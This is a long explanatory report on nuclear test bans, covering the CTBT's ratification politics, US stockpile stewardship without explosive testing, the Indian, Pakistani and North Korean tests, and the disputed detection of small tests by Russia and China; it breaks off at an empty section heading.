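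The end of the Cold War made tests less valuable. In 1985 the United States was developing a new generation of weapons, but by 1993 its armed forces did not even want the safety devices that the permitted tests were meant to try out. The Soviet Union had no new strategic missiles or bombers in development by 1991, and its economy was in crisis. Still, the Bush administration did not stop testing voluntarily. It carried out a test three weeks after Mitterrand announced the French halt, and lobbied against the moratorium until the final votes. Testing most likely stopped because the end of the Cold War left governments with little to lose by ending it, and because campaigners and legislators made it politically damaging to continue. Zubok argues in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* that the anti-nuclear movement influenced Gorbachev's thinking about disarmament, so the two causes overlap.

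### A treaty that 44 states can block

The treaty's negotiators could have set an easier condition for its entry into force. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the same conference had just completed, required ratification by any 65 states. Sweden suggested 40 for the test ban, including the five nuclear powers. But Britain, Russia and China insisted that the ban must also bind India, Israel and Pakistan, which had stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Naming only those three alongside the five would have seemed to recognise them as nuclear powers, which Egypt and Japan, among others, opposed. The negotiators therefore included them in the longer list in Annex 2, of conference members that had nuclear power stations or research reactors.

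India had called for a halt to testing as early as 1954, but by 1996 it wanted the five powers to commit themselves to eliminating all nuclear weapons within ten years, arguing that the ban would otherwise preserve their lead. It refused to sign and blocked the treaty in Geneva, where decisions needed consensus. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against, according to the Peace and Health Blog.

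The rule's supporters meant it to put pressure on the reluctant states, but Johnson argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty would probably never have taken effect under a similar rule, because France and China did not join until 1992. The United States had proposed a conference at which states that had ratified could waive the requirement, but the final treaty lets such a conference discuss only how to speed up ratification. Several of the nine states whose ratifications are still missing can now cite one another as a reason to hold out. By Graham's account, China is waiting for the United States. Egypt has tied its decision to Israel's joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position.

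### The Senate's vote and the duty of a signatory

Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in 1997. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, held it back for two years, and then the Republican leadership scheduled a vote at less than two weeks' notice. When it was clear that the treaty would fall well short of the two-thirds it needed, 62 senators signed a letter asking to postpone the vote, but a few opponents refused to allow it. On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, with one senator voting "present". Only four Republicans supported it.

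Opponents argued that monitors could not reliably detect very small or decoupled tests, so Russia or China might cheat while the United States complied. They also doubted that the laboratories could keep certifying ageing warheads indefinitely without tests. The methods meant to replace testing were unproven, and the laboratory directors would not guarantee them. Since the treaty had no end date, the United States might discover a fault in its arsenal and be unable to test the repair. Supporters replied that it could then withdraw, and that it had already stopped testing, so the treaty would mostly restrain others. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and four of his predecessors backed the treaty. The doubts about verification and reliability were serious, but the rushed timetable and the hostility from Clinton's impeachment also affected the result.

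After the vote, the United States still had some obligations as a signatory. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, bars a signatory from defeating a treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention either, but it accepts much of it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined. A full nuclear test would almost certainly defeat the purpose of a test ban, but subcritical experiments and preparations at a test site would not.

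After the vote, some Republicans argued that the Senate had ended this duty. The Clinton administration told other governments that the duty still held, because the president speaks for the country on whether it still intends to join. A president can end the duty with a letter, as George W. Bush did in 2002 for the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. No president has sent one for the test ban. Rusten reports that in 2025 the United States told the United Nations it was "not currently pursuing" ratification, wording that does not rule out ratifying later.

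## How weapons laboratories replaced nuclear tests

Every year since 1999, the US weapons laboratories have vouched for the country's ageing warheads without exploding any, which senators who opposed the test ban that year doubted they could do. The laboratories rely on a programme of experiments and computer simulation called stockpile stewardship (the stockpile is the set of warheads a country keeps). President Clinton set it up in 1993, the year after the last American test, an underground explosion on 23 September 1992. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, now runs it. Los Alamos and Livermore are responsible for the nuclear parts of warheads, and a third laboratory, Sandia, handles most of the other parts.

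### What the tests were for

Weapons designers used most tests to develop new weapons, which they could sometimes do quickly. George Miller, who later became director of Livermore, recalls in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (2025) that he took over a design group in 1974 after its new design fell short of expectations. The group then designed, built and successfully tested a completely different one in about four months.

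Other tests checked that a fire or a crash could not set off a nuclear explosion, or exposed military equipment to radiation. Only a few checked whether an existing type of warhead still worked, and even those involved compromises. According to Miller, the United States almost never tested a warhead in conditions close to those of its intended use, and it carried out far too few tests for meaningful statistics on reliability. Tests also revealed little about why a weapon worked, because little information escapes from inside an exploding warhead. Designers could work out the yield and a few other broad features, but they had to calculate the details. The experts who certified warheads in those years were already relying on judgement, and tests were one of several kinds of evidence they used.

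Laboratories can manage without nuclear tests more easily for some purposes than for others. Assessing ageing weapons is easiest, because the original design has already worked and the laboratories need to judge whether a change in its materials matters. Lasers and X-ray machines can reproduce some of the radiation from a nuclear explosion, but not all its effects at once.

Safety is harder to assess, because the zero-yield standard rules out some experiments that directly test what would happen in an accident. During the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, American scientists secretly carried out very small experiments of this kind, which they did not count as nuclear tests. None released more nuclear energy than four-tenths of a pound of high explosive, but they would violate today's standard. Miller considers such experiments poor value for the data they provide.

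New designs are the hardest case for simulation. Miller thinks simulation is good enough as long as a design stays close to ones the United States has already tested. A radically new concept would go beyond the evidence from those tests.

### Checking simulations against old explosions

A simulation calculates from the laws of physics how a warhead would behave. Scientists check it by simulating weapons that the United States exploded before the halt and comparing the results with measurements from those tests. During the testing years, they had to adjust their programs to match each test, sometimes differently for two weapons of the same family, so they could not safely predict much beyond the tests they had matched. Miller reports that today's simulations match broad categories of warhead with few adjustments, though no single method yet reproduces the whole test record.

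Part of the improvement comes from computers, which have become about ten million times more powerful in thirty years. Brandon Williams (2026), who heads the NNSA, says in *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* that Livermore's El Capitan, ranked the world's fastest computer in 2025, can do 1.8 quintillion (1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup>) calculations a second. Better theory and experiments also helped. Since the 1960s, simulations of past tests had seemed to show energy going missing, in violation of a basic law of physics. The laboratories explained this only after testing had ended.

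New experiments provide data that the old tests could not. In tunnels under the former Nevada Test Site, now the Nevada National Security Sites (NNSS), scientists use chemical explosives to shock plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. NNSS reported that the 34th of these subcritical experiments since 1992 took place in May 2024 and recorded data on more than 200 channels. The experiments have averaged about one a year, and the NNSA plans to reach three a year by the end of the decade. At Los Alamos, scientists use a powerful X-ray facility to take pictures of mock warheads, made without weapons plutonium, as explosives crush them.

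The most expensive of these machines, the National Ignition Facility at Livermore, fires 192 laser beams to compress and heat a tiny capsule of hydrogen until its atoms fuse. In December 2022 the fusion released more energy than the lasers had delivered to the target, a result called ignition. In April 2025 the facility set the current record of 8.6 megajoules, just over four times the 2.08 megajoules the lasers delivered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, published before ignition was achieved, Livermore's director, Kim Budil, called ignition one of the last unsolved scientific challenges of stewardship. The facility lets scientists study materials at temperatures and pressures otherwise found only in nuclear explosions, and check whether ageing or small manufacturing changes affect a warhead's performance.

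The record shot released as much energy as about two kilograms of TNT, more than ten times the largest nuclear yield in the secret experiments of 1958 to 1961. The zero-yield standard still allows it, because hydrogen fusion involves no chain reaction of splitting atoms.

### Ageing plutonium and the yearly certification

Radioactive decay slowly damages the plutonium core, or pit, of a warhead. The United States stopped making pits in quantity at the end of the Cold War, so most of those in its arsenal are more than 35 years old. Technicians take apart a few warheads of each type every year to look for changes. In 2006 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, concluded that most types of pit would last at least a century. The NNSA nevertheless wants to make at least 100 new ones by the end of 2028 to meet what it calls present and future military requirements. Spaulding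 and Asplund (2026) argue in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* that the hurry addresses a problem that leading scientists say does not exist.

If technicians find that a material has changed, the laboratories measure the change and compare the old material with fresh samples. They then use experiments and simulations to estimate how the change affects the warhead. Finally, they compare that effect, and their uncertainty about it, with the warhead's margin, which is how far it is from failing. If the margin were too small, they could replace the part, alter the design to increase the margin, or recommend a nuclear test. Miller writes that in every case so far the risk has been minimal and a test would not have reduced it much.

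Each year the directors of the three laboratories and the head of US Strategic Command, which commands the country's nuclear forces, each send the president a separate assessment that must state whether any problem requires a nuclear test. Before signing, each director hears from the teams responsible for the warheads, from an internal group whose job is to find fault, and from a rival laboratory. Strategic Command has its own panel of experts. The directors had asked for a formal process of this kind when the United States gave up testing, because they regarded stewardship as a gamble. The process gave sceptics a reason to accept the halt, because the officials best placed to find a hidden fault had to report every year on whether there was one.

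Mark Schneider, whose 2025 paper for the National Institute for Public Policy argues for new tests, calls the certification "a quasi-political exercise" and says that the laboratories have acquired vested interests. Miller, who wrote his paper in reply, is not neutral, since he helped to create stewardship and once ran the programme that built the ignition facility. But he has also changed his mind since March 1992, when he told Congress that it would be imprudent to restrict testing further. He now recommends an outside review with access to the classified data, and says that the last one was in 1999.

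### The cost of not testing

Stewardship did not save money. The United States spent $548 million on nuclear tests in 1985, which Miller puts at about $1.65 billion in today's dollars. The NNSA has asked for $4.6 billion for 2027 for the research and engineering that support stewardship, including $910 million for simulation, $914 million for laser fusion and $1.5 billion for assessment and other experiments. It asked for $4.2 billion for 2026 and about $3.1 billion for 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. The 1985 figure covers only testing, though, and the laboratories also did a great deal of other research then.

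Schneider argues that the ignition facility's annual running costs, about $400 million, would pay for enough tests to assure the safety and effectiveness of the whole arsenal. Miller answers that the 1985 test programme cost four times as much in today's money, and that new safety and environmental rules would raise the price further. This comparison is a little unfair, because the 1985 budget paid for more than a dozen tests and Schneider thinks far fewer would be enough. Miller argues more convincingly that even a successful test would not show how a particular change affects a warhead, so the laboratories would still need their computers and experiments. Testing would then either add to the cost of stewardship or take money from its budget.

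Most of the money for American warheads goes to work other than research and engineering. Williams requested $27.4 billion for all weapons activities in 2027, including $4.9 billion for making pits, which is more than the whole research and engineering budget.

### Why the most experienced testers would lose most

The halt has been cheap for the United States in military terms, because it can maintain its arsenal without tests and already has far more test data than anyone else. The Arms Control Association's testing tally, which counts explosions set off together as one test, gives these totals:

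| Country | Tests | Last test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | September 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 715 | October 1990 |
| France | 210 | January 1996 |
| Britain | 45 | November 1991 |
| China | 45 | July 1996 |
| North Korea | 6 | September 2017 |
| India | 3 | May 1998 |
| Pakistan | 2 | May 1998 |

The US government's own total is 1,054, because it includes 24 tests that it carried out jointly with Britain.

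However fast their computers are, scientists have less evidence that a simulation is right if they can't check it against measurements from real explosions. The United States has about a thousand tests to check against, more than twenty times as many as China, so it would learn little from another test, while China could learn a good deal. If every country resumed testing, the United States would therefore lose much of its lead. Several experts made this argument to Losey (2025), in *Experts*, after President Trump called for new tests.

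The argument is weaker for Russia, which inherited the results of 715 Soviet tests and lags mainly in computing. Test totals also exaggerate the American lead somewhat, since many early explosions tested designs that nobody would build today. And the argument assumes that other countries would respond to a new American test with tests of their own. If the United States could test alone, it would lose none of its lead, though it might still damage its relations with other countries.

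By the same reasoning, the halt is a greater disadvantage for countries that have run fewer tests. India complained in 1996 that a ban would preserve the lead of the established powers, and it was partly correct. France was better placed because it had used its last test series partly to collect data for simulations. China had the least data of the five established powers apart from Britain, which could draw on American help. Stewardship therefore explains American restraint better than Chinese restraint, which must have had other causes, such as the bargain over the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995.

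### Old data, new warheads

The United States tested the basic designs in its present arsenal before 1992, so Schneider's comparison of stewardship to putting aircraft into service without flight-testing them is misleading for that arsenal. The comparison becomes more apt as warheads age or change, because the newest test data are now 34 years old and most of the people who collected them have retired. Los Alamos's director, Thom Mason, said in *Nuclear Security in the 21st Century* (2026) that over half of the laboratory's staff had been there for less than five years. Miller considers overconfidence the main risk for the laboratories. He doubts that a few demonstration tests would help, because they would probably succeed and make the designers even more confident. A long series of difficult tests, some of which could fail, might make the designers humbler, but he does not think it would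 be worthwhile.

Old test data are harder to apply to new warheads. Stewardship originally meant looking after existing weapons, as Mason points out, but Los Alamos is now designing the W93, a new warhead for submarine missiles, with production due to start in the mid-2030s. The laboratories are also making new components where they once reused old ones. Miller says that the new designs stay within well-tested limits and have larger margins than their predecessors, which should make a test less necessary. That assurance depends on how far designers depart from the old designs. In 2025 the NNSA set up a team to demonstrate novel weapons within two years and have them ready for use within another two. A novel weapon can still contain a nuclear design that the United States has already tested, but the short schedule leaves less time to find mistakes. The Congressional Research Service notes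 that some analysts expect new designs to lead to demands for tests.

Some supporters of disarmament object that stewardship works too well. The CTBT's preamble says that ending tests will constrain the improvement of nuclear weapons. Yet the United States now learns more about nuclear explosions from stewardship than it did from actual ones, according to Physics Today's *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security?*. Much of this knowledge concerns ageing and safety, but it also helps designers alter warheads. The objection is largely right about the United States, where the ban has slowed improvement less than its early supporters hoped. Allowing the laboratories to keep working probably helped the halt last, as allowing underground tests had helped the 1963 treaty, because it gave them less reason to campaign against the halt.

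Stewardship also preserves the ability to test. The NNSA has had no separate budget for test readiness since 2010 and relies on subcritical experiments and related work to maintain the necessary skills, though it would still need two to three years to prepare a full test. This partly addresses Kennedy's worry that a halt erodes readiness, and it also makes the halt easier to reverse. In Exchange Monitor's *Sen. Fischer says 'listen to the scientists'* (2026), Senator Deb Fischer, who chairs the subcommittee on nuclear forces, expresses faith in the laboratories' models but says it is "always good to be ready" to test.

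### What officials have said since October 2025

On 29 October 2025 Trump announced that he had ordered tests of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Three weeks earlier David Beck, his nominee to run the NNSA's weapons programmes, had told senators there was no current technical need for explosive tests, according to Exchange Monitor's *Rosen grills NNSA defense programs nominee on nuclear weapons testing* (2025). Soon after the announcement, Admiral Richard Correll, then the nominee to lead Strategic Command, said existing simulations were enough for the command's yearly certification, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Nominee Wants More B-21s* reported. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said on television that the planned tests would be "noncritical explosions", which the laboratories already carry out.

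Correll, by then in command, repeated his view in March 2026. He endorsed the latest certification and saw no need to test warheads, according to Navy Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026). In May, Wright told the Senate that the laboratory directors and Strategic Command had again certified the arsenal as reliable.

The NNSA has been moving away from stewardship as its main purpose. The three laboratory directors contributed essays to *From Stewardship to Transformation* (2025), a collection from CGSR, a research centre at Livermore, and Sandia's director called hers "Beyond Stewardship". In April 2026 Williams said in a speech that "the era of stockpile stewardship is over", and he told Congress that his agency would now focus on producing weapons. Mason called the remark about stewardship partly "an observation of fact", since the laboratories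 were already designing new warheads. Neither man announced a return to explosive tests. Williams's budget still includes more money for simulation and subcritical experiments, and he called stewardship a tremendous success.

The case for testing has therefore shifted from reliability to politics. At the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Energy* (2026), Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada pressed Wright on whether explosive tests were necessary. He replied that they were not needed to assure reliability, but that the president might have other reasons to order one. Williams, who had said at his confirmation hearing that he would not advise testing, agreed with Wright on the technical question. He added that the decision also had "a geopolitical and a political component", which he left to the president.

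## The tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea

In May 1998, India and Pakistan carried out the first open nuclear tests after the CTBT, largely to show that they had the bomb. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. All three countries stayed outside the treaty and kept their weapons, but none of the five long-established nuclear powers responded with an open test.

### What India and Pakistan exploded

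On 11 May 1998 India announced three simultaneous explosions under the Rajasthan desert. It said the largest, at 43 kilotons, was a hydrogen bomb, in which an ordinary atomic explosion sets off nuclear fusion. The others were a 12-kiloton atomic bomb and a 0.2-kiloton device. India announced two more small explosions on 13 May. Pakistan announced five explosions on 28 May and one on 30 May.

Both governments seem to have exaggerated. Terry Wallace, a seismologist at the University of Arizona, used readings from 22 stations around the world to estimate the yields, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pakistan, India Nuclear Claims Called Inflated*:

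| Date in 1998 | Country | Announced total yield | Wallace's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May | India | About 55 kilotons | 15 kilotons at most |
| 13 May | India | 0.8 kilotons | No explosion detected |
| 28 May | Pakistan | 40 to 45 kilotons | 9 to 12 kilotons |
| 30 May | Pakistan | 15 to 18 kilotons | 4 to 6 kilotons |

Such estimates are rough. *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty* (van der Vink, Park and colleagues, 1998) estimated the yield on 11 May at about 12 kilotons but gave a range of 5 to 25, because there was no explosion of known size at that site to compare it with. Even 25 kilotons is less than half of what India claimed.

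BARC (1998), the Indian research centre that designed the devices, defended the official figure with a calculation based on seismic waves that travel along the Earth's surface. The formula was M = 2.14 + 0.84 log Y, where M is the magnitude of those waves and Y is the yield in kilotons. An average magnitude of 3.62 gives 58 kilotons, almost exactly what India had announced. But the American readings that BARC cited ranged from 3.4 to 3.8, which the same formula converts to yields from 32 to 95 kilotons, so the close agreement is weak evidence for the official figure.

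Wallace thought the explosion was too small to be a full test of a hydrogen bomb. Ray Kidder, a former weapons designer at Livermore, replied that a hydrogen device could still have produced it. The dispute matters because a failed hydrogen bomb would have given India a strong technical reason to test again.

The explosions India claimed for 13 May are more doubtful. Van der Vink and colleagues calculated that a station at Nilore in Pakistan, 750 km away, could have detected an explosion as small as 10 tons, or perhaps 100 tons if loose sand had muffled it. India claimed 800 tons, but the station recorded nothing.

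### Condemnation, sanctions and a way back

On 29 May the president of the UN Security Council said that the tests were contrary to the "de facto moratorium" on testing, according to Kyodo's *Text of U.N. Security Council resolution on N-tests* (1998). The Council was holding two non-signatories to a practice rather than a treaty. On 6 June it unanimously adopted Resolution 1172, which condemned the tests, demanded that both countries stop testing and called on them to end their weapons programmes. The resolution also called on all states not to test, so the Council's five permanent members, the long-established nuclear powers, were restating a rule for themselves too.

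In the debate (United Nations, 1998), Costa Rica's delegate admitted that the Council had not protested against earlier tests, "for reasons of global balance". Pakistan's delegate said that the five powers were seeking legitimacy for their own arsenals. The resolution imposed no sanctions, and Sergey Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador, said the sanctions adopted by individual countries were unjustified.

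A 1994 law made American sanctions automatic. They stopped most aid, arms sales and government credit, and the United States also opposed new World Bank loans except those for basic human needs. Japan froze new loans, and Australia suspended non-humanitarian aid. Pakistan suffered more than India because it depended heavily on foreign lending.

Congress began to ease the American sanctions within about two months. In July 1998 it exempted credit for food exports, partly because American farmers were about to lose wheat sales to Pakistan, and in October it allowed the president to waive most of the other measures for a year. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, George W. Bush wanted both countries' help, and on 22 September he lifted the remaining test-related sanctions, a little over three years after they were imposed.

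India declared a moratorium on testing in May 1998, soon after its tests, and Pakistan followed in June. At a summit in Lahore in February 1999, the two countries agreed to maintain their moratoria unless "extraordinary events" jeopardised their supreme interests, a condition borrowed from the exit clause of the 1963 treaty.

India later received a larger reward despite its past tests. It gained access to foreign reactors and uranium, which it would risk losing if it tested again. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries formed in response to India's first test in 1974, had barred most nuclear trade with countries that did not accept international inspection of all their nuclear facilities. It exempted India on 6 September 2008, at the urging of the United States. India's foreign minister had restated the test moratorium the day before, and the exemption cites India's commitments.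 The exemption does not state that a test would automatically end the trade, but several members said they would expect it to. American law is stricter, because the 2006 act that permitted nuclear trade with India cancels the permission if India tests. Pakistan has no exemption from the group's rule.

### North Korea's six tests

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003. It carried out all its tests in tunnels under a mountain at Punggye-ri, in the north-east of the country. Outside estimates of the yields vary widely, and the figures here are approximate:

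| Test | Estimated yield | Security Council resolution | Main new restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | Under 1 kiloton | 1718 | Trade in heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods; luxury imports |
| 25 May 2009 | 2 to 5 kilotons | 1874 | Nearly all arms exports; more searches of cargo |
| 12 February 2013 | 6 to 16 kilotons | 2094 | Banking and transfers of cash |
| 6 January 2016 | About 10 kilotons | 2270 | Coal and iron exports, with exceptions; searches of all cargo |
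| 9 September 2016 | 10 to 25 kilotons | 2321 | Annual limit on coal exports |
| 3 September 2017 | 100 to 250 kilotons | 2375 | Textile exports; limit on oil imports |

The Council adopted all six resolutions unanimously. The first legally barred North Korea from testing again, which the CTBT does not yet do for any country. North Korea broke that ban five times. The early sanctions mainly targeted its weapons programmes and its elite. From 2016 they targeted the whole economy, and further resolutions in 2017, after missile launches, banned all coal exports and tightened the limit on oil. South Korea's trade agency, KOTRA, estimated that North Korean exports fell by about 86 per cent in 2018.

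In April 2018, before his first summit with President Trump, the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, announced a halt to nuclear and long-range missile tests. The next month his soldiers blew up the tunnel entrances at Punggye-ri in front of foreign journalists. Talks with the United States broke down in February 2019, and at the end of that year Kim told party officials that he no longer felt bound by the halt. North Korea resumed long-range missile launches in 2022. But it has carried out no known nuclear test since the 2018 announcement, even though Kim disavowed the halt almost seven years ago.

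He could end it at short notice. North Korea restored tunnel No. 3 around May 2022, according to Daily NK, while the others remain closed. 38 North's *North Korea’s Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2023) judged the tunnel capable of hosting a test but found no sign that one was imminent. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6* (2026), delivered in September, still described the site as prepared for a test. But the mountain has become less stable. *N. Korea nuclear tests reactivated dormant faults* (Jung, 2026) describes a study that counted about 60 earthquakes there between the first and sixth tests and about 1,330 since. The strongest reached magnitude 3.4.

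By February 2026 the world had gone longer without a known nuclear test than at any time since 1945, as the analyst Ankit Panda pointed out in NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026). The previous record was just over eight years, between Pakistan's last test and North Korea's first.

### Why no major power followed

India's tests in 1998 lifted the ban on American testing that Congress had passed in 1992, but the United States did not resume testing. Opponents of the CTBT used the South Asian tests to argue against ratification. They said that nobody could verify the treaty, because India had surprised American intelligence and some of the announced explosions had left no seismic trace. The tests may therefore have damaged the treaty's chances in the Senate in 1999.

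One explanation for the major powers' restraint is that all three countries that tested were outsiders. They had made no promise under the CTBT, so their tests did not suggest that Russia or China was cheating. This helped, but it can't be the whole explanation. The Soviet Union cited tests by France, another outsider, when it resumed its own in 1961, while the United States did not resume after China, a rival, tested in 1993. A government's response also depended on whether it wanted to test, since it could use an outsider's test as a pretext or overlook even a rival's.

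The military balance better explains why the established powers did not respond with tests of their own. India's and Pakistan's explosions were about the size of the Hiroshima bomb and did not make the established powers' warheads any less effective. Even North Korea's much larger explosion in 2017 gave the United States no reason to doubt its own weapons. The United States may need better missile defences or firmer promises to allies in response to a small new arsenal, but a nuclear test would provide neither.

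Of the major powers, China had the best reason to respond to India. It had stopped testing less than two years earlier, and India's prime minister, Atal Behari Vajpayee, had cited the threat from China in a letter to Clinton justifying the tests. But China already had hydrogen bombs and a large lead over India, so it had little to gain from another explosion. Pakistan had no such lead, and it was the only country for which India's tests directly changed the balance. It tested 17 days later, and its delegate told the Security Council that it had been "left with no choice". The comparison with China is imperfect, because Pakistan had never tested before and its government was under strong domestic pressure to match India, but it still suggests that the major powers' restraint depended partly on who was testing.

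Condemnation probably reinforced this restraint more than it caused it. The major powers had not rushed to test before the Council met, and voting for a resolution against another country required little of them. But by 2017 they had repeatedly voted to condemn nuclear tests, and North Korea was under heavy sanctions for conducting them. Any of the five that resumed testing would have had to explain why its own tests were different.

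The tests also raised little suspicion, because the governments responsible wanted them known. The CTBT's monitoring network was unfinished in 1998, with 61 per cent of its seismic stations running, but it automatically recognised the explosions of 11, 28 and 30 May among some 70,000 seismic events, according to Physics World's *India and Pakistan lied about nuclear tests* (1998). It later detected all six North Korean tests. It did not detect the explosions that India said it carried out on 13 May 1998. Rajagopala Chidambaram, who chaired India's Atomic Energy Commission, presented them as proof that the network could miss small tests, in Rediff's *Pokhran II exposes failure of CTBT seismic network, says Chidambaram* (1998). He was right if the explosions took place, but India had announced them anyway. Other governments therefore did not have to decide how to respond to a secret test, a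 much harder problem that has since arisen with Russia and China.

### The price of breaking the norm

The breaches also support a harsher view, that the norm restrained only countries with little need to test. India and Pakistan now have well over 150 warheads each. The sanctions on them were brief, and India later gained access to nuclear trade. Canada's delegate warned the Security Council in 1998 against adding the two countries to the official list of nuclear powers, but keeping them off it has done little to limit what they can build.

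North Korea suffered far more for its tests, but it too kept its weapons. In Arab News' *North Korea showing ‘serious increase’ in ability to make nuclear weapons*, Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, put its arsenal at "a few dozen warheads". Trump put it at 57 in August 2026 and did not comment when a reporter asked about the goal of disarming North Korea, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update* (2026). The country is still expanding its production of enriched uranium, and the exterior of another extension to its Yongbyon plant was complete by late October, Grossi said in The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). Pressure on North Korea has also weakened. UN sanctions remain in force, but in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them, and the European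 Union complains that Russian officials now call the country's disarmament a "closed issue".

This view is largely right about weapons. A test ban was never likely to stop a determined state from building a simple atomic bomb, which van der Vink and colleagues note is possible without testing. A ban does make it harder to develop more advanced weapons, such as hydrogen bombs and warheads small enough for missiles. A state that breaks a test ban can comply again just by stopping its tests, whereas a state that exceeds an arsenal limit has to give up weapons first. India and Pakistan broke the norm against testing for less than three weeks and then observed it again, while keeping their warheads and what they had learned.

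The harsher view is less convincing about who held back, because India may well have needed another test. Arms Control Wonk (2009) lists a report from November 1998 that American officials thought India might test again because its hydrogen bomb had failed, and another from 2000 in which P. K. Iyengar, a former head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, pleaded for a second test. In 2009 K. Santhanam, a defence scientist who had helped run the 1998 tests, said publicly that the hydrogen bomb had underperformed. Successive governments rejected his assessment and kept the moratorium. The nuclear trade deal and the likelihood that Pakistan would respond with its own tests gave them practical reasons to keep it.

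North Korea's restraint since 2017 is weaker evidence for the norm against testing. Its designers may have learned what they needed from the last test, and China, its main trading partner, opposes further tests. India and Pakistan still differ in their support for a ban. Rusten reports that in October 2025 Pakistan voted for a UN General Assembly resolution supporting the CTBT, India abstained, and the United States cast the only vote against it.

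## Disputed small tests in Russia and China and the US threat to resume

The US government accuses Russia and China of secret nuclear tests. The alleged tests would be far smaller than most of those that India, Pakistan and North Korea announced, and too small for outsiders to confirm or rule out. President Trump has used the accusations to justify his threat to resume American testing.

### What zero yield means

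The five long-established nuclear powers each gave something up when they accepted a ban on explosions of any size in 1995 and 1996. American negotiators had first hoped to keep experiments that released as much energy as four pounds of high explosive. Zero was easier to agree on than any other limit, because any exemption would have favored some of the five over others and looked to other countries like permission to design weapons.

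The Clinton administration told the Senate in 1997 that the treaty did not need to define a nuclear explosion, and that a definition would probably have caused problems. Negotiators would have had to list which experiments remained legal, which would have reopened the argument over thresholds. The five left the definition out of the text. According to Rusten, they agreed among themselves that the treaty forbids any "self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction", meaning one that grows.

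The name "zero yield" is therefore slightly misleading, since the rule depends on the kind of reaction, not the energy released. A subcritical experiment is legal because the reaction dies out, even though some atoms split. A hydronuclear experiment goes just past the point where the reaction starts to grow, and then the device blows itself apart. Such an experiment is illegal even if it releases less energy than the chemical explosive that set it off. The two kinds of experiment would be very hard to tell apart from outside if they were done in a sealed steel chamber underground.

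The shared understanding is easier to dispute because it is not in the treaty. The State Department calls it "the U.S. 'zero-yield' standard" in its reports, which leaves open whether Russia and China apply the same standard. Rusten wants all three governments to confirm that they follow the zero-yield standard and to discuss privately how each interprets its moratorium.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

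An underground explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in all directions and mainly produces compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the ground as they travel. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other and produce stronger shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side. Seismologists compare the two types of wave to tell explosions from earthquakes. They also estimate how deep the source was, because nobody can dig a test shaft 20 kilometres deep. Seismic waves cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical. The International Monitoring System (IMS) uses stations that sample the air for radioactive gases, chiefly xenon, to determine that, but a small, well-sealed explosion may leak too little to detect.

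Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, says its network can identify nuclear tests of about 500 tons or more. It can detect much smaller events in some places. Two researchers at Livermore's policy centre found that records of past explosions at a known test site may help the network detect new ones there of a few tons or less (cited in Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). But an event that small may register clearly at only one or two stations, which is often too little to show what caused it.

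Decoupling makes identification harder still, because the hot gas first expands into the cavity and then presses more gently on its walls. The largest recorded reduction in the signal was by a factor of 70, in a salt dome, according to a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences that Liang summarises. The Academies expected a factor of only 20 to 40 in harder rock, such as the granite in which China used to test, and noted that a country trying to hide a test could not be sure how much of the signal the cavity would absorb.

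The treaty allows on-site inspections in doubtful cases, but only once it is in force. Any party could then request one, and it would go ahead if at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council agreed. Inspectors could search up to 1,000 square kilometres for aftershocks, radioactive gas and signs of digging. By not ratifying the treaty, the United States and China are both helping to block inspections that could support the US accusations or clear China.

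### The accusations against Russia

Robert Ashley, the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, made the modern version of the charge public in a May 2019 speech at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. The State Department repeated it in its annual reports on how other countries keep their arms control promises. The 2020 report said that Russia had carried out experiments that "created nuclear yield". The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* points out that in the next sentence the department admitted it did not know "how many, if any" self-sustaining experiments Russia had conducted in 2019.

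Those two sentences are compatible, because the first also covered earlier years. But "nuclear yield" is an imprecise term for an accusation of this kind, since a legal subcritical experiment produces a trace of yield too. The evidence was in a classified annex.

The new Biden administration repeated the charge in its first report, in April 2021, and added that the experiments had helped Russia develop new warheads, according to *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021). The administration suspended its concerns for 2020 because the pandemic might have interrupted the experiments. A Russian spokeswoman dismissed the report as "information noise".

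Two administrations with very different attitudes to arms control reached the same finding, which makes it harder to dismiss as a pretext. But their agreement doesn't let anyone else check the finding. The suspected activity is at the Novaya Zemlya test site, and experiments just over the limit would be thousands of times too small for the IMS to identify.

### The tremor of 22 June 2020

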